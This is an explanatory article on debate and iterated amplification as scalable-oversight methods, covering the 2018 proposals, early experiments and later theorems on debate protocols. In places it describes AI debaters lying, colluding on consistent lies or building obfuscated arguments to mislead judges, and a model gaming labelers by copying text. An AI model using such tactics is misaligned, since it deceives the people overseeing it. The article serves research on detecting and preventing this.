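# What became of AI safety via debate and iterated amplification after large language models

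## The supervision problem and the two proposals of 2018

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training artificial intelligence on tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Such tasks are a problem because training a system requires someone to tell good work from bad. Researchers at OpenAI published both methods in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, whose verdict determines their reward. In iterated amplification, a system learns to imitate a person who has copies of that same system as assistants. No AI system could argue competently in English at the time, so the first experiments used handwritten digits and small puzzles about graphs. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word across enormous bodies of text, arrived soon afterwards and made new kinds of experiments possible.

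### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting its internal numbers, its weights, in response to a measure of how well it is doing, usually called the training signal. In practice, this signal "has to come from somewhere", as Christiano and Amodei remarked in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), though textbooks tend to assume it exists.

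In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with the right answers attached, adjusting its weights until it reproduces those answers. In reinforcement learning, the system has no answers to copy, so it acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher reward. Self-play is reinforcement learning in a game where the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the opponent improves as the learner does. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned this way, and the rules of each game determined who had won.

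Most tasks have no such rules. Learning from human feedback uses people's opinions instead. People look at several outputs and pick the best, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People only have to judge a small sample of outputs, because the reward model scores the rest.

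A system can learn some tasks by imitating a person who demonstrates them. People cannot demonstrate some other tasks but can recognize when they are done well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot that does a backflip through controls no human would find natural. The supervision problem begins with tasks that a person can neither demonstrate nor judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy, frontier science and the security of a large computer network as examples.

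One workaround is to wait for results. A country's growth over several years carries some information about its economic policy, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years learns very slowly. Another is to reward something measurable that usually accompanies the real aim. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of using users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The proxy works reasonably well until an agent tries hard to maximize it, when the easiest way to score highly may be to keep up false appearances or manipulate the users.

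Researchers now call work on the supervision problem scalable oversight, a term that covers any method that helps a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work in the same way once they could not. Leike's team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without crisp criteria and had made little headway, and Leike concluded that "to this day it is an unsolved problem".

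### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed having the AI systems point out what the judge would miss. The simplest version of their debate game has two debaters and five rules.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks over the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The instruction might read: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
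5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximize its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska". The judge learns little from this answer alone, since there may be a better place. Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and the judge would now side with him. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge would have felt certain about Bali before hearing about the passport, and about Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

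Each debate follows a single line through the tree of everything that could bear on the question, whereas a conversation between friends would range over beaches, the weather in February and whether Hawaii might do instead. If Alice responds to Bali by changing her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The full justification for the right answer is the whole tree, which no judge could read. Irving and colleagues argued that a single line chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest of the tree, and compared this to Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero to answer it, keep asking for replies until the game ends, and then count the score.

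The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim holds, three further hopes become reasonable. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that ordinary training by self-play would get close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no thought for safety, since the game doesn't restrict how a debater works inside. In theory, with ideal play, the game also lets a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of computational problems.

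The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, a user who asks a question gets only the opening answer from rule 2, although a system could simulate a debate privately to improve it. The purpose of the debate is to shape that opening answer, since a debater that expects a capable attack learns to open with an answer that will survive it.

Irving and colleagues themselves raised the objection that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. Part of their reply was that the game does not force anyone to lie. Unlike participants in a courtroom or debating club, who are assigned sides, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the true one. The researchers also considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a prior definition of honesty to reward, so debate relies instead on opposition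 between the debaters, who could agree on a consistent set of lies if they had a common interest.

The debate proposal also left open the worry that a judge might believe whatever fits an existing opinion, regardless of what Bob says. Training might also cycle. Both debaters could become honest and, without practice, get worse at exposing lies, so that one could go back to lying and win for a while. In OpenAI's public announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving conceded that although self-play had worked for Go and other games, no theory guaranteed that it would reach optimal play in debate.

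People would also be too slow to judge every training debate. Irving and colleagues planned to train a model on a sample of human verdicts and let it decide most debates. They expected the model to need relatively few verdicts because they assumed that judging a debate takes less ability than winning one.

### The amplification loop

Christiano and colleagues started with a human expert, H, who splits a hard question into easier ones. Amplify^H(X) denotes H working with several copies of X, the system being trained. Four processes run in parallel.

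1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion. X answers it. H asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer A. A log keeps the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H', learns from these transcripts to predict what H does, that is, which subquestion H asks next and what answer H finally gives.
3. H' takes H's place, and Amplify^H'(X) answers a much larger number of questions, each of which yields a pair of Q and A.
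4. X learns by supervised learning to produce A directly on seeing Q.

The amplification step combines H, or H', with copies of X. The distillation step trains X to give the same answers immediately and on its own. The human predictor H' is used to reduce the amount of human data needed. It has to learn only how to break questions down and combine the answers, which should take far less human data than learning to solve the questions. But its training can never quite stop, because as X changes, so do the subanswers that H must respond to.

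At the start X answers at random, so Amplify^H(X) is in effect H alone. X first learns to answer the few questions that H can manage without help. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle. X learns the answers to those in turn, which lets Amplify^H(X) answer still harder questions. If H asks k subquestions each time, a question that passes down through n levels rests on about k^n answers at the bottom. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues hoped to end with a system that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H". Training never requires running the whole team, because each round uses a single level of splitting. The finished X answers directly, possibly by a method unrelated to the way H split the question.

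Their extended example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Copying human judgment would reproduce human mistakes, and data on long-run outcomes take ten years to arrive. H can instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. H can break usefulness down into the needs of particular routes and groups of riders, likely ridership, and the frequency of delays. Cost includes construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how much later expenses count against present ones. H makes value judgments when combining the parts, for instance in weighing a saving against longer waits for some riders. X should learn these judgments, and so the goal, as it learns to forecast.

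The loop works only if a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues stressed that this is a modest requirement, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one. The copies can work one after another, and they avoid the office politics that slow down human teams. The argument leaves open whether small gains keep adding up over many rounds, or whether some questions cannot be split.

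Christiano had sketched the idea a year earlier in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, has a network that suggests moves and a slow search that uses the network many times to find better ones. Training teaches the network to suggest the search's moves immediately, which makes the next search stronger. Amplification replaces the search with a person who consults helpers. A reader commented under the essay that a game of Go eventually has a winner, which stops the network from drifting away from reality, while amplification has no such event. A reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect. In the 2018 paper, the lack of any external objective became the method's defining feature, and what counts as a good answer depends only on how H combines the parts.

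### Why the authors thought the two roughly equivalent

Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers, each with a different third author. Irving and colleagues reported that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Both methods work through a tree of questions too large for anyone to read. In debate, two opponents select one branch to follow, while amplification covers the tree by repeatedly splitting questions into smaller ones. Computer scientists can define the complexity class PSPACE through either games between opponents or recursion, and Irving and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods should be able to handle a similar range of questions, at least in theory.

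They also compared the parts of the two proposals. Amplification needs an answerer, a questioner that asks subquestions, and a checker that checks and combines the results. The answerer corresponds to one debater and the checker to the judge. The questioner corresponds to the other debater, but it imitates the subquestions people ask, whereas a debater looks for whatever will most damage its opponent's case. Training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers brings amplification close to debate, and training debaters partly on statements written by people makes debate more like amplification.

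Irving and colleagues called the equivalence between debate and amplification "far from exact". A debate yields one verdict on the whole exchange, while amplification gives feedback at every step. Debate as they described it uses reinforcement learning, and the easiest forms of amplification use supervised learning. Debate also works better when a question has very many possible subquestions, because a debater needs to find only the one that matters. For example, if a judge can compare any two destinations, a debate can find the best vacation in two moves. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification would need a knockout tournament, whose number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of places.

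Christiano and colleagues noted that amplification and debate differ in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers them and has no stake in the main question, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater with a case to defend. The debater might slant its answers, but its opponent has an incentive to expose this. Amplification has no opponent, so H must notice bad subanswers unaided.

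### The first experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of an image, while the debaters saw the whole image. This extra information stood in for superior ability, because no system at the time was suitably better than its judge at anything one could debate. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, four or six in all, and the judge then scored which of the two digits better fitted those pixels. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge beforehand on random pixels and kept it fixed during the games. Training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the true digit during the game, and debate has to work without that knowledge.

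The judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when shown six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of games when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

The judge had an easier task in the debate, where it compared only two digits, than unaided, when it had to choose among ten. But the liar got an attempt with each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest side lost if any one of them succeeded. Irving and colleagues also ran a harsher version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge's first choice among all ten was wrong. The honest side won 74.4 per cent of these debates with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four, about 15 and 11 points above the unaided judge's accuracy. The gain therefore does not come merely from narrowing the choice to two, though much of it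 depends on making the liar commit to one digit.

The debaters in this experiment were not trained. A search procedure with full access to the judge picked each pixel after 10,000 trial continuations per move. This imitates ideal play but doesn't show whether training would produce it. The experimenters also assigned the honest and lying sides, although the proposal lets debaters choose. The dishonest debater could select misleading pixels but could not invent them, whereas any statement in a verbal debate may be false.

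For that harder case Irving and colleagues had only a website where people could play. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. They argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal a single pixel. In informal games at OpenAI, for which nobody reported win rates, the honest player usually won. This was so even though players tended to limit how fast the judge could ask questions, because making up a detailed lie takes effort.

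Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five puzzles whose solutions a computer can check. A short hand-written program took the place of H and split each question into smaller ones for X to answer.

| Puzzle | What X had to answer | How the program split the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an element lands after many applications of the same shuffle | Apply half the number of steps, then the same number again | 7,000 |
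| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Look up the definition, then ask for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group to which a point belongs | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance that remains | 24,000 |
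| Wildcard search | A sum over all strings that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where element 5 lands after twelve shuffles. The program queries X for where 5 lands after six. If X outputs 9, the program queries X for where 9 lands after six and returns the result. X learns to give the answer for twelve directly, and can then be used to work out the answer for twenty-four. The instances grew from size 8 to size 64 as X's accuracy rose.

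On all five puzzles, X learned almost as fast as a comparison system trained on the correct answers, but used roughly twice as much computation per question. The comparison system needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed only the calls in the table. This supports the claim that learning to split a task can require much less supervision than learning the task itself. Each answer depended on several correct answers from the level below, so errors carried upwards and X was less accurate on harder questions than on easier ones.

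The experiment did not test the assumption about people, because the program always split questions correctly and received true answers to the most elementary ones, such as where a single shuffle sends an element. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their results gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a system could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce.

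### What pretraining changed

Both papers describe agents that start untrained. In iterated amplification, the agent X begins by answering at random. In debate, Irving and colleagues saw a random start as an advantage, because Alice at first has to beat only a random Bob, and the task gets harder as both improve. Arguments in natural language were a distant aim. Irving and colleagues judged that open-ended dialogue models "remain far from human performance", and the announcement of debate said it used images because language modelling was too weak. Christiano and colleagues mentioned in passing that modelling the human H on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model.

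Such models came quickly. Pretraining means training a network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a large collection of text before giving it a particular task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), whose authors included Christiano, Irving and Amodei, combined pretraining with learning from human feedback. It started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the predicted score.

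One addition has no counterpart in the 2018 papers. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y on input x, π the model in training and ρ the original pretrained model, the quantity to maximize was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The second term penalizes the model for giving an output a higher probability than the pretrained model would, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model found gibberish that scored well. The penalty also let labelers reward only a quality such as a cheerful style and rely on the pretrained model for grammar and staying on topic. Part of the definition of good output therefore came from the pretraining text instead of the human judge.

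This greatly reduced the amount of human judgment that training required. Models each trained on 5,000 comparisons wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerful prose and 86 per cent for vividly descriptive prose.

Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the model's summaries to human ones by 96 to 4 on Reddit posts and 84 to 16 on news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. In its news summaries, 98 per cent of the sentences came whole from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and they found 29 of the 30 news summaries they checked to be accurate. But labelers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human summary, so Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many labelers were checking for copied text because it is quick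 to do. Supervisors had therefore rewarded something other than what they wanted, even on a task that any reader can judge with a little patience.

Ziegler and colleagues presented their work as a step towards amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the last of these, in which agents trained from feedback help people evaluate the next agent. All three need systems and people to communicate, and people communicate complicated things in language. But Ziegler and colleagues thought language models were "unlikely to be ready for these tasks in their full generality".

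Starting from a pretrained language model changes the amplification loop. In the 2018 version, X learned everything it could do by imitating H and H's helpers, so both its ability and its values came from H. A language model already has most of its ability before the loop begins. The early rounds, in which X slowly learns what H can do alone, become largely unnecessary, and the model may also be able to propose subquestions. But from the first round, H's helpers have habits learned from the writing of millions of other people, so the resulting system is no longer, even ideally, a large team of copies of H.

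Debate fits language models more easily, because the rules of the game don't specify what kind of system a debater must be. Two copies of a model can argue in English when prompted, without any self-play. This made experiments easy to run, but the proposal's case for expecting honesty applies to debaters trained towards optimal play, and a model that is only prompted to argue has had no such training.

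Language models also changed the human's role in both schemes. The 2018 plans required models of the judge in debate and of H in amplification, both trained on records of real people's decisions. A language model can judge a debate or split a question without such records. A laboratory can therefore run either procedure without people, and it looks much the same from outside.

### The six parts of each proposal

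Each proposal combines six parts, and later work could keep some of them and drop others.

| Part | Debate | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Rewarding answers that the judge cannot check alone | Producing training answers that H cannot produce alone |
| Mechanism | An opponent exposes flaws until the dispute is small enough to judge | H splits the question, and copies of X answer the pieces |
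| Training loop | Self-play, with only the opening answer in use afterwards | Repeated amplification and distillation, with only X in use afterwards |
| Human source of judgment | A human judge, or a model trained on human verdicts | A human H, or a predictor H' trained on H's decisions |
| Absence of outside ground truth | The verdict is the only reward | The combined answer is the only target |
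| Theoretical guarantee | A PSPACE theorem, for judges who make no errors and debaters without limits | An informal argument that modest gains accumulate round by round |

The two entries in the last row are not equally strong. Debate had a theorem, although Irving and colleagues called the link to complexity theory an analogy and did not expect practical systems to go as far as the theorem. For amplification, the 2018 paper offered a plausible mechanism and a key assumption, which it supported with the record of human organizations.

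The absence of outside ground truth makes either method hard to test. An experimenter has to know the right answer to tell whether a judge reached the right verdict, as Irving and colleagues did with their digits and Christiano and colleagues with their puzzles. Christiano and colleagues kept the correct answers out of X's training and used them only to score X and to train the comparison system. Irving and colleagues relied on the correct labels more heavily, both to train the judge beforehand and to decide which debater would argue for the truth. An experimenter who has the answers may be tempted to also reward the debaters or X for matching them, but a system trained that way no longer tests either proposal on the problem it was meant to solve.

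## What theory proves about debate, and under which assumptions

A mathematical proof can cover questions whose answers nobody knows, which an experiment cannot easily do, but it assumes idealized debaters and an idealized judge. Most theoretical work on debate since 2018 has tried to make those assumptions less extreme.

### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the effort of solving them grows with the length of the question. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one would take far longer. It belongs to PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE contains P and NP,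 along with problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that outputs only "true" or "false". Without help, H can solve the problems in P. If one debater, Alice, may first give H a piece of evidence x to check, the answer to a question q is yes when some x satisfies H(q, x), which gives NP. If the other debater, Bob, may then reply with y, Alice needs an x that makes H output "true" whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and the class of problems grows. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. The proof takes only a few lines because a textbook theorem already puts every PSPACE problem into this alternating form.

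Irving and colleagues used counting prime numbers as an example. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and the judge can only add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must state how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. Bob then picks a half where her figure is false, and she has to split that half in the same way.

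| Disputed range | Alice's claim | True count | Her figures for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules against Alice. Hiding the extra prime elsewhere would not have helped her, because a wrong total always has at least one wrong half, and four halvings always leave a single number. For the primes up to 2^100, the debate would need 100 halvings. Checking every number would take 2^100 tests, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues knew of needs roughly 2^50 steps.

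### What the theorem takes for granted

Bob has to know which half contains the false figure. Up to 16, he can count, but up to 2^100 he needs exact counts that no real computer could produce. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

The theorem also covers only optimal play, which trained systems will at best come close to. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest, but conceded that this hope was "far from a solid argument". The theorem assumes that H never makes a mistake in applying its own rule. Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do, but they left open whether people are above that threshold.

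Irving and colleagues also admitted that the theorem has a gap for random processes. Halving works for checking a long simulation, such as a forecast of a physical system. Alice states where the system is at the end and at the midpoint, Bob disputes one half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. But if each step involves chance, Alice can choose the chance events that suit her. She might report a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob has no single step to dispute, though the whole sequence is implausible. Fixing all the random numbers in advance as part of the question would save the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical systems could learn to debate that way and left the problem open.

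### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power was the first to cause trouble. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, such as making a vague statement early on and later claiming to have meant whatever was convenient. The researchers changed the rules to stop these tricks. Against vague statements they added cross-examination, in which a debater may question a separate copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate has gone since the statement. A liar then has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting a copy. With unlimited debaters, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE, to the class NEXP.

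One trick survived all the changes. The dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrated such an obfuscated argument with RSA-2048, a published number of 2,048 binary digits. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but finding its factors is famously hard. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by picking a number X and asserting that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but choosing reliably between them at every stage would amount to factoring RSA-2048.

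In the prime-counting game, Bob would have to guess. If each step of the debate halves the range in which the smaller factor lies, about a thousand steps are needed, and by guessing each time Bob has about one chance in 2^1000 of reaching the error. Almost every debate would end with the judge checking a true statement and siding with the liar.

In debates about physics puzzles, the debaters had a general recipe for supporting a wrong answer with an argument whose flaw was hard to locate. They picked a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. They used it to support their answer, then defended the subclaim in the same way. After ten independent steps, the odds are about a thousand to one that a wrong answer rests on at least one false subclaim. But nobody planned which subclaim would be false, so even the debater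 who built the argument cannot point to it.

Here lying can be easier than refuting a lie, contrary to the central claim of 2018. The liar needs only a series of plausible guesses, while a refutation may require a search that no one can carry out. The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two had around 30 parts each with less than half of the argument written out, and the largest disagreement over any final part was between near certainty and 96 per cent confidence. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

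Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are claims with a written proof that a limited checker can verify using random choices. This removes most of the gain from NP to PSPACE. It also makes debate less useful, since the debaters could write out the whole proof and let a model trained to imitate human checkers read it. Barnes and Christiano expected the problem to limit amplification too.

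Their evidence about people consists of worked examples, and they didn't report how often judges were fooled. They didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But they found no general way to recognize obfuscated arguments, and they constructed one for every physics question they had been studying.

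### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. They modelled human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings cannot be inspected. Some of the most powerful results on verifying long computations, which concern a single prover, fail when the computation consults an oracle. The researchers recovered efficient checking by having two provers compete.

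In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out the entire computation behind her answer, including every point at which it calls for human judgment. Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, honest debaters do work proportional to T log T, and the judge consults a human a fixed number of times, however large T is. Obfuscation fails because any error must appear in a written step, and Bob has enough computing power to check them all.

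A second protocol handles the chance events that the 2018 theorem could not. At each step, Alice states the probability of each outcome. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides which outcome occurs, so neither debater can control the result alone. Bob may stop the process if he thinks a stated probability is wrong, and the judge then samples human opinion on that step.

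Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Suppose Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters check only that study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This theorem assumes that a small change in how people answer the individual questions changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The number of human judgments grows with K². In the worst case K is as large as T, and the protocol saves nothing. Even at K = 1, the judge would have to sample the disputed step millions of times with the constants in the published protocol, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants when they formalized the theorem in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs.

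The protocol also requires Alice to write out a complete argument that people could check if they had the time, although the judge reads almost none of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this requirement is hard to meet because an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that only it can follow, while the version that people can judge is too long for it to produce. One could use the short route as a guide and expand only the disputed parts, but a debater could then bring back the obfuscation problem by splitting the question into parts that neither side can resolve.

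Brown-Cohen and colleagues also change deployment. They keep running the debate after training, without people, rather than using only the opening answer, and they trust Alice's output only if Bob raises no objection.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to splitting questions in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob now only has to state how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the error.

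1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong. She also has to state whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted.
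5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimate.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob estimates that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the main claim no chance. Alice must now show that Bob is wrong about one subclaim. The one she picks will probably be true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns very little. Bob can therefore reject the false claim without locating the flaw.

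But Bob could give the same estimate if all ten subclaims were true. He would then be completely wrong about the main claim, but Alice could only show that he was ten points off. To prevent this, the theorem requires an honest Alice to use a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if shifting the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the truth of the main claim with probability at most ρε. When ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10, and it rises with every subclaim added. Suppose instead that a drug works if most studies support it, and that two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

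The theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, can answer all the subquestions and has a stable argument with d levels, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with computing needs not too far above hers, who holds her average reward to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. Lying more often therefore lowers the most that Alice can earn. The second half holds even when Alice's argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true answers. It would reject many mathematical proofs, in which one bad step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested leaving those to proof-checking software and keeping debate for questions with many pieces of uncertain evidence.

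With this repair, Bob's workload includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The protocol therefore needs small q, although it saves most over a full search when ρ is far smaller than q. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so any single answer may still be wrong. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing how to construct him, but each step of the construction needs access to the true answers, so training would have to find Bob some other way.

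The equilibrium is also weaker than the one proposed in 2018. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. Bob's best response may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a well-adapted opponent.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

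### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then removed several of these weaknesses. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim at random for further debate.

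Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her, and that a majority would be enough. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false, so checking one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false subclaim would overturn the result and Bob would have to check them all, so the rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

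If every split has sensitivity at most ρ, Bob catches a false answer after d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For example, a tree with three levels and 99 subclaims at each split has 970,299 final questions. If ρ = 4, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 repeated debates would catch it 99 per cent of the time. Bob needs to know only how much each subclaim could affect the conclusion, not which subclaims are false.

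This guarantee holds for each question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expected this to make training more stable. The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues proved that nothing much better is possible under the usual assumptions. If a protocol treats human judgment as a black box, it needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. To do better, a protocol would have to exploit known structure in how people judge. Li and colleagues considered it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, though they thought a milder assumption might help.

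### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. The debate itself may be much longer than the part the judge reads.

Suppose the answer to the disputed question is the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂(s) bits to identify Bob's choice among the circuit's s gates, then three more bits for that gate's value and its two inputs.

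Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that debates in which the judge makes a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input length can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short piece of advice that depends only on the input length. The judge can't do much better, since any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires at least about log₂(n) queries. Their figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits is log₂(n) itself. The method above needs more if the check is complicated. For example, a circuit of a trillion gates would take about 43.

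These are bits in a precisely defined calculation, so the theorem does not mean that a person could settle a policy dispute by reading 20 words. It also assumes, once again, that debaters have unlimited computing power, because Bob must always be able to find the faulty gate. Debate query complexity therefore does not address the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed debaters with limited computing power and judges that are opaque language models among the open problems.

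### Judges who make mistakes

The theorems above assume that the human answer to the last small question is correct, or that it varies randomly around the right average. Real judges also repeat the same mistakes. A judge who believes that 15 is prime would uphold Alice's false count of seven every time, because at each stage the only false figure is the one that leads to 15. Alice can choose her lies so that the debate ends on a question the judge gets wrong.

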